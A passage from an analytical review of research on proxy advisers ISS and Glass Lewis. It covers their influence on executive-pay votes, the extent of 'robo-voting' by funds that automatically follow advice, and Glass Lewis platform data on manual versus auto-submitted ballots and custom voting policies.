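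Much of this disagreement came from the advisers' different methods. ISS concentrated on companies with poor returns and checked whether pay had risen anyway. Glass Lewis compared each company's pay and performance with those of its peers and measured the gap between the two. It graded companies on a curve, so the worst tenth got an F even if their shares had done well. The advisers agreed most when high pay went with very poor returns. They agreed even less often on directors than on pay, with both objecting in 13.6% of the cases where at least one did.

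That leaves 293 pay plans that one adviser opposed and the other supported. By any single standard of a good plan, one adviser was wrong each time, so at least one of the two was wrong on 147 or more of the 1,275 plans, which is more than the 144 that ISS opposed in total. There may be no single standard, and clients of the two firms may want different things from a pay plan. But a fund manager that picked its adviser for the price or the software, and then followed the recommendations, would have opposed pay plans at a largely different set of companies depending on which adviser it picked.

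The advisers did more than apply a checklist, contrary to critics' claims. Ertimur and colleagues found only one feature that automatically led ISS to oppose a plan, a type of severance clause in new or amended contracts. This clause accounted for 22 of ISS's 144 objections. Other disputed features, such as discretionary bonuses, were also common in plans that ISS supported.

Share prices offer some evidence that ISS's objections contained new information. In the days around an ISS report opposing the pay plan, the company's shares fell by an average of 0.5% to 0.7% relative to companies of similar size. The fall was concentrated among companies where earlier votes had shown no sign of trouble over pay. It was no larger at companies that later disputed the recommendation or changed their pay, which is evidence against the explanation that investors were reacting to the prospect of a costly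 fight. Glass Lewis's objections had no measurable effect on prices.

Companies also changed their pay plans to suit the advisers. Larcker, McCall and Ormazabal (2012), in *The Economic Consequences of Proxy Advisor Say-on-Pay Voting Policies*, studied 2,008 companies facing their first mandatory votes and found that many had made such changes beforehand. The changes were more common where the company had reason to expect an objection and where ISS could sway many of its shareholders. A company's shares fell by an average of 0.42%, adjusted for risk, on the day it announced a change. Larcker and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the advisers' policies led boards to make worse decisions. They acknowledge other possible explanations, including that investors took the announcement as a sign that the board expected trouble.

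Disney changed its plan late. In early March 2011, it urged shareholders to disregard ISS's objection. About two weeks later, it removed the feature ISS disliked, and ISS switched its recommendation the same day.

Many boards waited for the vote before changing their pay plans. Ertimur and colleagues followed 269 companies that ISS had opposed in 2011 and found that 55% reported making changes in response to the result. ISS had warned that it might oppose a company again if more than 30% of votes went against its plan and the board did not respond adequately. Of the companies with 25% to 30% opposition, 32% made changes, compared with 72% of those with 30% to 35%. Share prices did not react noticeably even to the most substantial changes.

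Most of these results would fit an adviser that is good at spotting weak pay plans but has no reliable way to fix them. However, Larcker and Tayan cite work by Dey, Starkweather and White in which companies that engaged with ISS after receiving low support on pay went on to earn positive returns. ISS's objections in 2011 seem to have been worth considering, but the evidence is too thin to say that they deserved to move a quarter of the votes.

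### Trust or inattention

The discontinuity study cannot show why the vote shifted by 25 percentage points. It counts funds the same way whether they had good reason to trust ISS, read its report and found it convincing, or submitted their ballots without anyone opening them.

Some results hint at how much shareholders examined pay plans themselves. Malenko and Shen compared companies that all had ISS's support. Those just below the cutoff had passed an in-depth review, while most of those just above had not needed one. If the reviews weeded out bad plans and many shareholders also examined the plans themselves, the reviewed companies should have won more votes. They did not, so either the reviews were poor at telling good plans from bad, or most shareholders were not doing their own research.

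The size of the main estimate also suggests that either few shareholders were voting on their own research or their research turned up different things from ISS's. If many shareholders had spotted the same bad plans as ISS through their own research, the ordinary gap in support between plans ISS opposed and plans it supported should have been larger than the effect of ISS's advice. In this sample both were about 25 points, though the discontinuity estimate has such a wide margin of error that the match could be partly luck.

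Many institutions had access to reports from both ISS and Glass Lewis, and could have used one adviser's opinion to check the other's. Ertimur and colleagues looked for investors who opposed a plan only when both advisers did, and found no sign of them. Opposition was 24.4 points higher when only ISS objected, 12.7 points higher when only Glass Lewis did, and 38.3 points higher when both did. The last figure is roughly the sum of the other two, which suggests that each adviser had its own followers.

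Companies' counterarguments had no visible effect either. Forty companies filed public protests against ISS's analysis before the vote, and they faced slightly more opposition than other companies that ISS opposed, perhaps because their pay problems were worse. Eight companies changed their pay plans instead. ISS reversed its recommendation on all eight, and opposition fell to the level at companies it had supported from the start. Shareholders may have been responding to the better plans or to the new recommendations.

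Opposition was 5.6 points higher when ISS's report flagged several serious concerns than when it flagged one, so some shareholders must have either read the reasons or seen the problems themselves, rather than following the recommendation blindly. Attention also seems to fall when markets are volatile. Shu found that ISS had more influence over its customers at such times, with a spike in the 2008 financial crisis, presumably because fund managers were busy with their portfolios.

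To distinguish trust from inattention, a researcher would need recommendations that were plainly wrong and a record of who rejected them. Larcker and Tayan report that such research has become harder because the advisers have withdrawn their recommendations from the databases that academics used.

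## The funds that almost always follow their adviser

A fund that follows its adviser on nearly every ballot for a year is more likely to be inattentive than one that merely agrees often. Matsusaka and Shu looked for funds that "robo-voted", or followed their adviser this closely, among 14,582 mutual funds that cast more than 65 million votes from 2008 to 2021. The company that runs a family of mutual funds generally decides how they all vote. Matsusaka and Shu report in their CLS Blue Sky Blog post that about a third of fund families robo-voted in 2021, yet robo-voters could have changed the result of fewer than 2% of corporate elections.

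### How a filing reveals the adviser

Matsusaka and Shu used Shu's method to infer each fund's adviser from the format of the fund's published votes. Funds report these votes on Form N-PX. For years the SEC didn't prescribe the form's layout or wording, so each voting platform used its own.

Shu gives the example of a shareholder proposal at Apple's 2019 meeting. BlackRock's filing called it "Disclose Board Diversity and Qualification", while TIAA's description began "Shareholder Proposal regarding". ISS and Glass Lewis run public websites where some clients display their votes, and each site has its own wording and table layout. BlackRock's filing matched the ISS site, and TIAA's matched the Glass Lewis site.

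The match directly identifies only a fund's platform, not its adviser. Matsusaka and Shu (2022), in *Does Proxy Advice Allow Funds to Cast Informed Votes?*, point out that a fund might use ISS's platform without buying its recommendations, or buy the recommendations and vote on another platform. They checked the results against fund prospectuses, which often name the adviser, and found that both cases were rare. The method also assigns each fund at most one adviser, although some large funds buy advice from more than one.

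It may not work on recent votes, because the SEC has standardised the form. Funds must now describe most items in the words of the company's own ballot, according to Vedder Price's *SEC Adopts Enhanced Proxy Voting Reporting Requirements for Funds and Managers*. The new form came in with the 2024 season, according to Glass Lewis' *Additional Proxy Vote Disclosure is Coming for the 2024 Proxy Season*. Anyone repeating the count today would probably have to rely on prospectuses.

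### What the cutoffs allow

The average mutual fund voted on 1,504 proposals in 2017, according to *Funds and Proxy Voting*, an analysis by ICI, the fund industry's trade association. With that many votes, a fund could reject 15 recommendations in a year and still meet Matsusaka and Shu's 99% cutoff, but only one under their 99.9% cutoff.

A fund that rejects ISS's advice only 15 times can still be scrutinizing its votes. If management opposed every shareholder proposal, ICI's figures imply that ISS and management disagreed on about 8% of proposals that year, or about 120 of the 1,504. A fund could study all 120, reject ISS's advice on 15 of them (one in eight), and still count as a robo-voter. Meeting the 99.9% cutoff is better evidence of inattention.

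In earlier work, Shu used a stricter test, counting a fund family as a robo-voter only if it sided with ISS on more than 99.9% of the votes where ISS and management disagreed. By that test, 23% of ISS's customers robo-voted in 2017, up from 12% in 2006. The 2017 group was 31 investors managing $213 billion. The investment firm AQR, which critics had singled out, followed ISS on 99.9% of all votes but only 97.5% of the disputed ones, so it did not count as a robo-voter.

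Investors that agree with ISS about equally often overall can vote very differently when ISS opposes a proposal. Proxy Insight, a voting data company, compared ten large investors' votes on executive pay in the US and UK in 2015 and 2016 with its own reconstruction of ISS's recommendations. Dimensional agreed with ISS 93.6% of the time and Northern Trust 90%. When ISS opposed a pay plan, Dimensional opposed it every time and Northern Trust only 12.7% of the time.

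### A third of the families, 2% of the votes

At the 99% cutoff, 22% of fund families robo-voted with ISS in 2021, 4% with Glass Lewis and 6% with management, for a total of 33% (the figures are rounded). At the 99.9% cutoff, the total was 20%. Robo-voting was about equally common among the two advisers' customers, at 35% for ISS and 33% for Glass Lewis. It increased between 2009 and 2013, then stayed roughly level.

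These families cast about 2% of the votes at the average company in recent years, and 1.4% in 2021. That is smaller than their share of all fund families, which counts a firm with a few small funds the same as Vanguard. If mutual funds cast 30% of the votes at a company, the average robo-voting family would have about a tenth as many votes as the average family that did not robo-vote.

Most corporate elections are also lopsided. In ICI's data for 2017, directors won an average of 95.7% of the shares voted, and a group with 1.4% of the votes cannot change such a result. Matsusaka and Shu found that the winning margin was smaller than the robo-voters' share in less than 2% of elections. Robo-voters might have been able to change somewhat more elections than that if "margin" means the gap between votes for and against, because each switched vote narrows that gap by two.

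Even so, 2% of the roughly 26,000 proposals that ICI counted for 2017 would be about 500. Matsusaka and Shu also acknowledge that close votes may be the most important ones. But robo-voters would have changed those results only if nearly all of them had looked into the proposals and then voted the other way, which is unlikely.

Malenko and Shen estimated that an ISS objection moved about 25% of the vote on executive pay in 2010 and 2011, but mutual fund families that robo-voted with ISS cast only 1.1% of all votes in 2021. Unless these families' share has collapsed since 2011, nearly all of ISS's influence must come from investors who are missing from this count, or who follow ISS on many disputed votes but not on nearly all votes.

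One of the two groups that Matsusaka and Shu say they leave out is pension funds, where they suspect that robo-voting is substantial. Paul Rose gives some evidence for this in the Manhattan Institute's *Proxy Advisors and Market Power*, reporting that in 2020 the Teacher Retirement System of Texas voted with ISS 100% of the time and New Mexico's Educational Retirement Board did so 99.8% of the time.

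The other group is partial robo-voters, which decide a few issues for themselves and leave the rest to the adviser. The State of Wisconsin Investment Board followed 94% of ISS's recommendations to vote "for" in 2020, too low a share to qualify as a robo-voter. But Rose sorted five years of the board's votes by topic and found that it matched ISS almost perfectly on 34% of topics. It followed ISS in all 275 votes on whether to release directors from non-compete restrictions, including 29 where ISS recommended voting against. This fits the board's policy, which is generally to follow its adviser unless it has written a rule of its own.

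Large fund managers may do something similar. Shu cites BlackRock's head of corporate governance, who said that its analysts do not examine every shareholder proposal closely, and that an analyst takes one up once the advisers have identified an issue. Shu also found that funds with more ballots relied more on ISS than other funds did when ISS agreed with management, but no more when it disagreed. A fund that works this way examines the disputed votes but may never notice a bad recommendation that management agrees with.

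Including both groups would raise the 2%, perhaps by a lot, and increase the number of elections that automatic votes could decide, but nobody has measured by how much. The answer has some legal importance because in December 2025 SEC Commissioner Uyeda suggested that investors who automatically follow an adviser on shareholder proposals aimed at influencing control of a company might legally form a group, which would have to make a disclosure if it owned more than 5% of the shares. Mutual funds that robo-vote with ISS would fall well short of 5% at a typical company, so the theory would depend largely on pension funds and others that the study omits. Ervine (2025), in *Robo-Voting*, notes that automatic votes are hard to distinguish from independent decisions that happen to agree.

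### Other counts

The best-known count comes from the American Council for Capital Formation (ACCF), a think tank with corporate funding. In 2018 it listed 175 asset managers, with over $5 trillion in combined assets, that had voted with ISS more than 95% of the time. That threshold is low, because on ICI's figures an investor that always voted with management in 2017 would have agreed with ISS about 92% of the time.

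ACCF's shorter list is more persuasive. Placenti, in a paper that ACCF commissioned, reports that 82 of the managers, with $1.3 trillion, agreed with ISS 99% of the time on both management's and shareholders' proposals. A manager is unlikely to match ISS that closely on shareholder proposals by coincidence, because in 2017 ISS supported 65% of them, while funds as a whole voted for them only 35% of the time.

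Rose counted 114 institutions that robo-voted in 2020, slightly fewer than in 2019. To qualify, an institution had to vote on at least 100 resolutions in each year and match at least 99.5% of one adviser's recommendations to vote "for". But the test doesn't count recommendations to vote against. An investor that voted for every item would score 100% even if it had never read ISS's recommendations. One that always backed management would just miss the cutoff, at about 98.7% on the 2017 mix of proposals.

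Iliev and Lowry (2013), in *Are Mutual Funds Active Voters?*, found that about 25% of mutual funds voted with ISS on nearly everything over five years, which is close to Matsusaka and Shu's more recent estimate. They used six characteristics, such as size and turnover, to sort funds by how much reason each had to do its own research. On contentious pay votes, the funds with the least reason followed ISS 86% of the time, compared with 15% for those with the most.

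| | Investors covered | Period | Cutoff | Robo-voters | Sponsor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matsusaka and Shu | US mutual fund families | 2008–2021 (results for 2021) | 99% or 99.9% agreement with own adviser or management | 33% or 20% of families | Academic study |
| ACCF | Asset managers and pension funds with over 100 votes | From as early as July 2012 to October 2018 | 95% or 99% agreement with ISS | 175 or 82 managers | ACCF |
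| Rose | Institutions with at least 100 votes a year | 2020, compared with 2019 | 99.5% of one adviser's "for" recommendations | 114 institutions | Manhattan Institute |
| Iliev and Lowry | US mutual funds | Five years, published 2013 | 99% agreement with ISS | About 25% of funds | Academic study |

ACCF and Rose list robo-voters without saying how many investors they checked, so their counts can't be used to check the one-third figure. Their $5 trillion totals are also a poor measure of voting power, because an institution's total assets can include bonds, property and foreign shares, none of which carry votes at US companies.

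Matsusaka and Shu's own 2022 paper reports a lower figure. Between 2004 and 2017, 16.5% of ISS's customers followed its recommendations more than 99% of the time. That paper covers earlier years and leaves out routine items, such as confirming the auditor, on which almost everyone agrees. It also omits fund families in any year when they don't appear in the SEC's log of visits to its filings website, and many of those families probably did no research.

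### Votes within three days

Companies have long complained that votes arrive as soon as an adviser opposes them. Four law firms tried to measure this by asking 100 companies about the 2016 and 2017 seasons. Thirty-five companies reported 93 recommendations against the board. Placenti, a partner at one of the firms, reports that an average of 19.3% of the total vote in 2017, up from 15.3% in 2016, was cast in line with ISS within three business days of an adverse recommendation.

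The numbers are rough. The same paper also gives ISS's 2017 average as 17.7%, without explaining why this differs from its other ISS figure, and Glass Lewis's as 11.8%. Placenti concedes that the sample was small and not random.

If the figures are about right, many investors voted before the company had a fair chance to reply. Of the companies surveyed, 68% said they needed at least five business days to make their case to shareholders. Investors can change an early vote, but Placenti writes that companies rarely persuade them to.

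A quick vote does not show that nobody read the report. Three working days is long enough to read one, and a fund that settled its view on a question years ago may need only minutes. The survey also does not give, for comparison, the share of votes that went against the recommendation in the same three days, or how quickly votes arrive after a favourable recommendation.

A late vote doesn't show that anybody looked, either, since a ballot awaiting auto-submission can sit unopened for weeks. Glass Lewis's figure may therefore be lower because its clients usually set their ballots to submit four days before the meeting, not because they read more carefully.

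The 19.3% is nearly ten times the share of votes that Matsusaka and Shu attribute to robo-voters. Some of the gap must come from pension funds, partial robo-voters and custom policies that happened to agree with ISS, and some may come from people who read the report promptly and were convinced.

### Which funds robo-vote

Fund families are more likely to robo-vote if they are small or offer index funds, which try to match the market. Shu estimated that offering an index fund made an ISS customer about 10 percentage points more likely to follow it blindly, after allowing for size. The largest index managers are an exception because they can spread the cost of a research team over trillions of dollars. Iliev and Lowry expected large funds, and funds that hold their shares for a long time, to do more of their own research, and the voting data supported this.

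ACCF claims that size makes little difference, because large and small managers agree with ISS at nearly identical rates. But it seems to have compared managers already on its list for agreeing with ISS more than 95% of the time, which leaves little room for a difference. Rose makes the more modest point in The Deal's *Activist Investing Today* that some very large funds robo-voted in 2020, while some small ones seemed to do their own research.

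A small fund may care little whether the advice is good. Matsusaka and Shu (2022) note that advisers usually sell recommendations together with a service that submits the votes, which saves clients much work. A fund can sensibly buy the package for the software and the legal protection.

Following the advice may lead a fund to vote differently than it would if it did its own research. Using the SEC's download log, Matsusaka and Shu compared funds that had downloaded a company's proxy statement with funds that had not. Glass Lewis's advice generally moved votes in the same direction as downloading the statement did, while ISS's more often moved them in the opposite direction. A download is a crude sign of research, and the funds that downloaded the statement may differ from the rest in other ways, though the result held up in several tests for such differences.

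The voting platform also seems to matter. *The proxy advisory industry*, a later version of Shu's work, examines funds that bought advice from both firms. Funds that voted on ISS's platform agreed with ISS 13 percentage points more often, and those on Glass Lewis's platform agreed with Glass Lewis 19 points more often. Both groups had access to both sets of recommendations, so the convenience of a pre-populated ballot is a plausible cause, but funds may also choose the platform of the adviser they already prefer.

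Iliev and Lowry (2026), in *Optional Shareholder Voting*, studied managers that feel free not to vote, such as hedge funds and private wealth firms. Only 44% of them vote on executive pay. The small ones tend to skip the vote or side with management, whereas mutual funds tend to follow ISS. This suggests that many indifferent investors respond to pressure to vote by following an adviser rather than doing research.

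### The industry's denial

At an SEC roundtable in November 2018, the lawyer for one investment firm called robo-voting "a red herring" and said, "It doesn't exist." ISS's chief executive, Gary Retelny, said that clients' custom policies governed 87% of the shares it voted. Katherine Rabin of Glass Lewis said that at least 80% of its clients' voting was customised. Before the roundtable, ISS (2018) had told the SEC that it bases its recommendations on the policies its clients select.

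Retelny's figure is a percentage of shares, so it is compatible with widespread robo-voting among clients. For example, ISS could have one client with 870 million shares and a custom policy, and nine clients with 130 million shares between them that use the benchmark. Custom policies would then govern 87% of the shares, but nine of the ten clients could still be robo-voting.

A custom policy can also produce almost the same votes as the benchmark. In Hu and colleagues' data, about 80% of the funds on Glass Lewis's platform had a custom policy, while Matsusaka and Shu found that 33% of its customers matched its recommendations at least 99% of the time. If both percentages applied to the same group, at least 13% of customers would have a custom policy that hardly ever changed a vote.

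The trade association ICI replied to critics that funds "don't automatically follow anyone's recommendations", pointing out that ISS supported 65% of shareholder proposals in 2017 while the funds supported 35%. That gap rules out robo-voting by most funds, but a large minority could still have been doing it. If a quarter of the votes had copied ISS exactly, the average would still have been 35% if the other votes had supported about 25% of the proposals.

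Hu and colleagues accept that some investors robo-vote, but think most use automation to carry out choices they made in advance. However, votes under a custom policy can also be cast without anyone reading them.

Some investors say that they follow an adviser. The Chicago firm Segall Bryant & Hamill rewrote its policy in 2020 to say that it follows ISS's guidelines on most issues, and its agreement with ISS rose from 97.2% to 99.7%. Stone Ridge Asset Management was less clear. Its policy said portfolio managers could override recommendations, but its votes matched ISS's 100% of the time in 2019 and 2020. Even near-total agreement does not prove that nobody reviewed the recommendations. Fisher Investments agreed with ISS on 99.8% of votes under a 2018 policy that required staff to review the recommendations for some of its strategies every year.

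## Voting-platform records: which ballots a person handled

Published votes show how a fund voted but not whether anyone looked at the ballot first. Glass Lewis has better evidence because its voting platform records the date each ballot was submitted. The firm gave Hu and colleagues these dates for shareholder meetings from 2011 to 2017. They used the dates to estimate that people submitted 36% of the ballots and the platform submitted the other 64% automatically.

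The records cover 4.8 million ballots that 333 institutions, mostly fund managers, cast for 25,046 funds at more than 31,000 meetings of US public companies. Many of these "funds" are probably accounts that a fund manager runs for a single client, since half held less than $2.5 million of US shares. For each ballot, Hu and colleagues could see when it was submitted and whether it followed the benchmark recommendation on every item. Glass Lewis removed its clients' names, so nobody can match the ballots to a fund's published votes or stated policy.

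### Telling a person from the platform

Hu and colleagues count a ballot as auto-submitted if it was submitted on the client's chosen auto-submission date or four days before the meeting, which is the most common choice. They count all other ballots as manual. For a Friday meeting, a ballot submitted that Monday is counted as automatic and one submitted on Tuesday as manual. For Monday meetings, they use six days instead of four because voting closes the Friday before.

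This method misclassifies some ballots in both directions. A ballot that a person submits on the Monday counts as automatic. Hu and colleagues know the auto-submission settings only at the institution level, and some institutions had several settings, so a ballot that the platform submitted on another date can count as manual.

Funds without a custom policy can be used to check the method because their pre-populated ballots contain the benchmark recommendations. If the method worked perfectly, all their auto-submitted ballots would match the benchmark. Of these ballots, 95.4% did, compared with 74.5% of the funds' manual ballots. The 21-point gap shrinks only to 19 points when Hu and colleagues compare each fund with itself and allow for differences between years and companies. The date therefore helps identify the ballots that people changed.

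The missing 4.6% gives a rough idea of the error. If it consists of manual ballots that happened to be cast on the automatic date, and these depart from the benchmark as often as other manual ballots do (about 25.5% of the time), then 18% of the "automatic" ballots were really manual (4.6 ÷ 25.5). For funds without a custom policy, that would raise the manual share from 21% to about 35%. The overall figure of 36% may therefore be too low, unless errors in the other direction offset this.

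The number of manual votes is also higher than the number of decisions people made. An institution usually has one team that decides how all its funds vote, and the 4.8 million ballots came from about 873,000 combinations of an institution and a meeting. One person may study a proposal once and then submit the same vote for dozens of funds. Three-quarters of the manual ballots from funds without a custom policy matched the benchmark on every item. Some of the people who submitted them had presumably studied the proposals and agreed with the benchmark, but others may have submitted them without studying the proposals.

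### Departures that nobody made by hand

Custom policies make it much harder to tell from a fund's votes whether anyone scrutinized them. Hu and colleagues grouped the ballots by whether the fund had a custom policy and whether a person submitted the ballot, then counted how many in each group matched the benchmark on every item.

| | Auto-submitted ballots that matched | Manual ballots that matched |
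|---|---|---|
| Funds without a custom policy | 95.41% | 74.45% |
| Funds with a custom policy | 74.43% | 52.08% |

The two figures near 74.4% are almost equal by coincidence. The 74.45% figure measures how often people without a custom policy submitted the benchmark recommendations unchanged. The 74.43% figure roughly measures how often a custom policy gave the same answers as the benchmark, and those ballots may have been submitted without anyone seeing them.

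Custom policies are so common that this greatly affects the totals. Multiplying the table's figures by the number of ballots in each group gives about 1.45 million ballots that departed from the benchmark, of which about 660,000, or 46%, were auto-submitted. A researcher who took each departure as a sign that somebody had examined the ballot would be wrong nearly half the time. Agreement with the benchmark is also a poor sign that nobody examined the ballot, since 54% of all manual ballots matched it completely.

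Auto-submitted ballots differed from the benchmark most often where investors disagree about what companies should do. When the ballot included a shareholder proposal on an environmental or social issue, auto-submitted ballots under a custom policy matched the benchmark only 58.6% of the time. At institutions that had made only a few changes to the benchmark policy, 90.8% of auto-submitted ballots matched it, compared with 67.1% at those that had made more. On directors and executive pay, most clients with custom policies were more lenient towards management than Glass Lewis was.

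If a custom policy is a decision made in advance, the votes it produces should resemble those the same fund casts by hand. Hu and colleagues tested this by comparing how often each fund and Glass Lewis supported certain kinds of proposal, separately for the fund's automatic and manual votes. The two were only loosely related, with differences in funds' manual voting explaining just 10% to 13% of the differences in their automatic voting. These measures are noisy, because Hu and colleagues had to infer votes on single proposals from whole ballots, and because funds vote manually at different kinds of meetings from those where they vote automatically. Some funds may also have paid for less customisation than they wanted. Even so, the weak relationship is consistent with custom policies that reflect a fund's views only approximately.

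The custom recommendations are confidential, and Hu and colleagues did not have them, so they cannot calculate how often a person rejected one. A manual ballot that departs from the benchmark may contain the custom recommendations unchanged.

### What brings a person to a ballot

People were more likely to submit a ballot themselves when the meeting was contentious. Hu and colleagues count a meeting as contentious if a proxy adviser opposes management on at least one item, an activist investor is running a campaign, or the company has called a special meeting outside its annual schedule. Comparing each fund's ballots within the same year, they found that manual voting was about 6 percentage points more common when Glass Lewis opposed management, 3 points when ISS did, 6 points when an activist was involved, and more than 13 points at special meetings.

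Manual voting was only about 3 points higher when a fund's holding was ten times as large. The earlier formula for the value of research implies a much larger increase, because the money at stake grows in proportion to the holding. One likely reason for the small increase is that an institution's team makes one decision for all its funds.

Some companies have disputes every year, and funds might always watch those companies closely, so Hu and colleagues used a difference-in-differences comparison. Suppose a group of funds votes manually on 28% of ballots at a company before a dispute and 35% during it, while their manual voting at companies without disputes rises from 28% to 29%. The estimated effect of the dispute is then 7 − 1 = 6 percentage points. The main comparison includes only companies that had a given kind of contentious meeting once or never during the period.

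Manual voting rose by 5.5 points when ISS opposed management, 7.5 when Glass Lewis did, 12.2 at special meetings and 5.8 at meetings with an activist campaign. It had not been rising before these events. After ISS's opposition, it remained 2.2 to 2.7 points higher in each of the next four years, perhaps because fund managers kept those companies on a watch list. The later effects of the other events were less consistent. Manual voting was 4.3 points higher two years after a special meeting but not clearly higher one year after. The rise after an activist campaign lasted one year.

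These results don't show that the adviser's recommendation caused people to examine the ballot. ISS might oppose a pay plan that had already been in the news, and fund managers might have reviewed the ballot anyway. But if people wait for an adviser's objection before looking, as BlackRock's analysts do with some shareholder proposals, they may miss cases where the adviser wrongly supports management.

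Glass Lewis opposed management on at least one item at 44% of the meetings and ISS at 40%, so limiting review to meetings with such warnings would still leave many of them.

### What fund families read before voting

A person can submit a ballot without having read anything about the company. Iliev, Kalodimos and Lowry (2019), in *Investors’ Attention to Corporate Governance*, measured reading more directly, using the SEC's log of visits to its filings website. Matsusaka and Shu used the same log to identify funds that had downloaded proxy statements. The SEC hides the last part of each visitor's internet address, but large investors often own whole blocks of addresses, so the visible part is enough to identify many of them.

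Iliev and colleagues used this method to trace 89 mutual fund families' visits before 7,993 meetings between 2011 and 2017. They counted how often each family opened a company's new or old proxy statements from 30 days before the latest one came out until the meeting. Their main measure also includes any other filing that the same computer opened on the same day. Vanguard, for example, made eight such requests 15 days before Apple's 2015 annual meeting and five more a week later.

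The five largest fund families opened these filings for only 29% of the companies they held shares in. Many fund families tended to read about the same companies. More than ten of the 89 families looked at the filings for 6% of the meetings, only one did for 17%, and none did for 5%. Families read more about large companies, poorly performing companies and companies in which they held larger stakes. They read less about companies whose rules made it hard for shareholders to change anything, although those shareholders might have had more to gain from change.

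Fund families also did 7.4% less of this research for meetings in the busy spring season, and the drop was larger for index funds, which own almost every company. When a meeting had a single controversial item, families that had read more were more likely to disagree with ISS about it. Reading may have led to independent judgement, although a family that already disagreed with ISS might read the filings to build its case.

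The 29% is probably an underestimate, because fund managers can read the same documents on a company's website or a Bloomberg terminal. But the sample biases the figure upward, because it includes only fund families that opened filings for at least 1% of their portfolio each quarter and leaves out those that hardly used the SEC's site.

The published version, *Investors' Attention to Corporate Governance* (2021), uses the spring rush to estimate how investors' research affects companies. Companies that meet in the busy season get less attention for reasons that have little to do with their quality, which makes the setting resemble an experiment. The article concludes that more research by investors leads managers to invest less and pay out more to shareholders. A Drexel LeBow summary under the same title puts the effect at 14.8% less capital spending and 19.7% fewer mergers and acquisitions.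 These effects are large for a study of who opened which documents, and they suggest that managers behave differently when investors are paying attention, though lower investment is not always good for a company.

Nobody has combined the two kinds of record. Because Glass Lewis's data don't include names, Hu and colleagues could not check whether the people who submitted ballots manually had opened the company's filings.

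### How a custom policy moves attention

A fund without a custom policy has to change the recommendations by hand to depart from the benchmark. Among funds that voted manually less than 10% of the time, those with a custom policy departed from the benchmark on about 20% of ballots, compared with about 5% for those without one. Hu and colleagues call this substitution, because work on the policy replaces work on the ballots.

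Hu and colleagues argue that a custom policy can also increase scrutiny where it is most useful. A team that does not have to study routine ballots has more time for a merger or a fight over board seats. It can also set more specific alerts than clients without a custom policy, whose basic alerts might flag every ballot on which the benchmark opposes management. Those alerts would flag 44% of meetings, which would not save much time. Hu and colleagues learned about these alerts from interviews and have no data on which ones clients used.

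Clients with a custom policy also see the benchmark recommendation, and a disagreement between the two can be a signal, as Hu and colleagues' model shows. Suppose the benchmark recommendation is to vote against a busy director, and such recommendations are right 80% of the time. Every shareholder gains 1 from electing a good director and loses 1 from electing a bad one. The fund also cares whether the board oversees environmental risks, which half of boards do, and values that oversight at β = 0.65.

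Without a custom policy, the fund would follow the benchmark and vote against the director. Research would change its vote only if the director turned out to be good, which has a 20% chance. The gain would be 1, or 1.65 if the board also oversees environmental risks, for an average of 1.325. Research is therefore worth

20% × 1.325 = 0.265

multiplied by the importance of the vote and the chance that the fund's vote decides it.

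With a custom policy, the adviser has already checked whether the board oversees environmental risks. If it does, the custom recommendation is to vote for the director, because the expected value, 0.20 − 0.80 + 0.65, is just above zero. Now research would change the fund's vote if the director turned out to be bad, which has an 80% chance, and would save it 1 − 0.65 = 0.35. So research is worth

80% × 0.35 = 0.28

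or slightly more than before. If the board does not oversee environmental risks, both recommendations are to vote against, and research is worth only 0.20.

The signal encourages research only within a narrow range. A fund with β = 0.9 cares so much about environmental oversight that it would lose little by supporting a bad director on a board that provides it. For that fund, the disagreement cuts the value of research from 0.29 to 0.08. If the benchmark is right with probability p, the disagreement encourages research only when

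2p − 1 < β < 2(2p − 1) ÷ (1 + p)

With p = 80%, custom policies can increase research only if β is between 0.60 and about 0.67, while the model allows values up to 1.2. Below 0.60, the custom recommendation never differs from the benchmark. The model therefore gives little reason to expect custom policies to increase research. The case for them depends more on alerts and saved time, which Hu and colleagues discuss but don't include in the formal model.

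The voting records fit the idea that custom policies redirect attention. Under the tailored policies in this table, Glass Lewis applies the client's own voting rules.

| Share of ballots that people submitted | No custom policy | Tailored policy | Ready-made policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meetings | 21.1% | 40.0% | 4.1% |
| Glass Lewis opposes management | 21.6% | 45.8% | 4.5% |
| ISS opposes management | 21.5% | 46.0% | 4.9% |
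| Special meetings | 22.7% | 47.5% | 7.1% |
| Activist campaigns | 21.1% | 56.3% | 6.3% |

Funds without a custom policy voted manually only slightly more often at contentious meetings. Even when an activist was campaigning, the platform automatically sent almost four-fifths of their ballots. Funds with custom policies increased their manual voting much more, though the platform still automatically sent more than half of their ballots at special meetings. In the strictest comparison, which accounts for differences between funds, companies and meetings, having a custom policy added 5.0 points to the rise in manual voting when Glass Lewis opposed management and 11.7 points to the rise at special meetings.

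Fund managers who care about voting may both write custom policies and look at important ballots, so the policies may not be what causes the attention. Institutions with custom policies run an average of 68 funds, compared with 14 for the others, and are more likely to be able to pay for a specialist team. Hu and colleagues partly address this by comparing funds that voted manually equally often overall. Those with custom policies still devoted a larger share of their manual votes to contentious meetings. But a good team might focus its manual votes on those meetings even without a custom policy.

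The model also predicts that a custom policy reduces attention to meetings that are not contentious, but in the simplest comparison, funds with custom policies voted manually at those meetings 6.6 points more often than other funds. They may have voted manually even more often without the policy, but the data cannot show whether they would have.

Comparing funds within the same family removes some of these differences, because one team usually handles them all. In this comparison, funds with custom policies had a manual voting rate 14 percentage points lower than funds without them. The figure depends on only eight institutions that had both kinds of fund, and Hu and colleagues warn against putting much weight on it. They suggest that a team researches votes for most of its funds and submits them by hand, but lets a custom policy vote for a fund with unusual aims, such as environmental ones.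 If so, the policy saves the team from doing the research twice, and the lower rate doesn't mean that the team studies fewer companies.

Comparing funds' votes before and after they adopted custom policies might settle more of this, but Glass Lewis did not record when clients adopted them. Hu and colleagues know which funds had a custom policy in 2020 and 2022, and assume that each fund's status was the same in 2011–2017. That seems reasonable, since only one institution changed its status between 2020 and 2022 and voting patterns show no sudden breaks in the earlier years. Researchers would still need something close to random assignment of policies to funds to learn what effects custom policies have.

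### Policies picked from a menu

Funds that chose a ready-made policy looked at the fewest ballots and departed from the benchmark the most, so their votes alone would make them look like the most independent investors on the platform. People submitted only 4.1% of these funds' ballots, and the rate seldom exceeded 5% to 7% even at contentious meetings. The auto-submitted ballots matched the benchmark 50.5% of the time, and 32.5% of the time when there was an environmental or social proposal.

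Only 347 funds, or 1.4%, chose a policy from the menu. They held shares in an average of 93 companies, compared with 50 for funds with tailored policies, so studying each ballot would have taken them more work. Choosing from the menu costs less than developing a tailored policy, and Hu and colleagues expect it to attract funds that have strong views but place little value on any single vote. Their model predicts only substitution for such funds.

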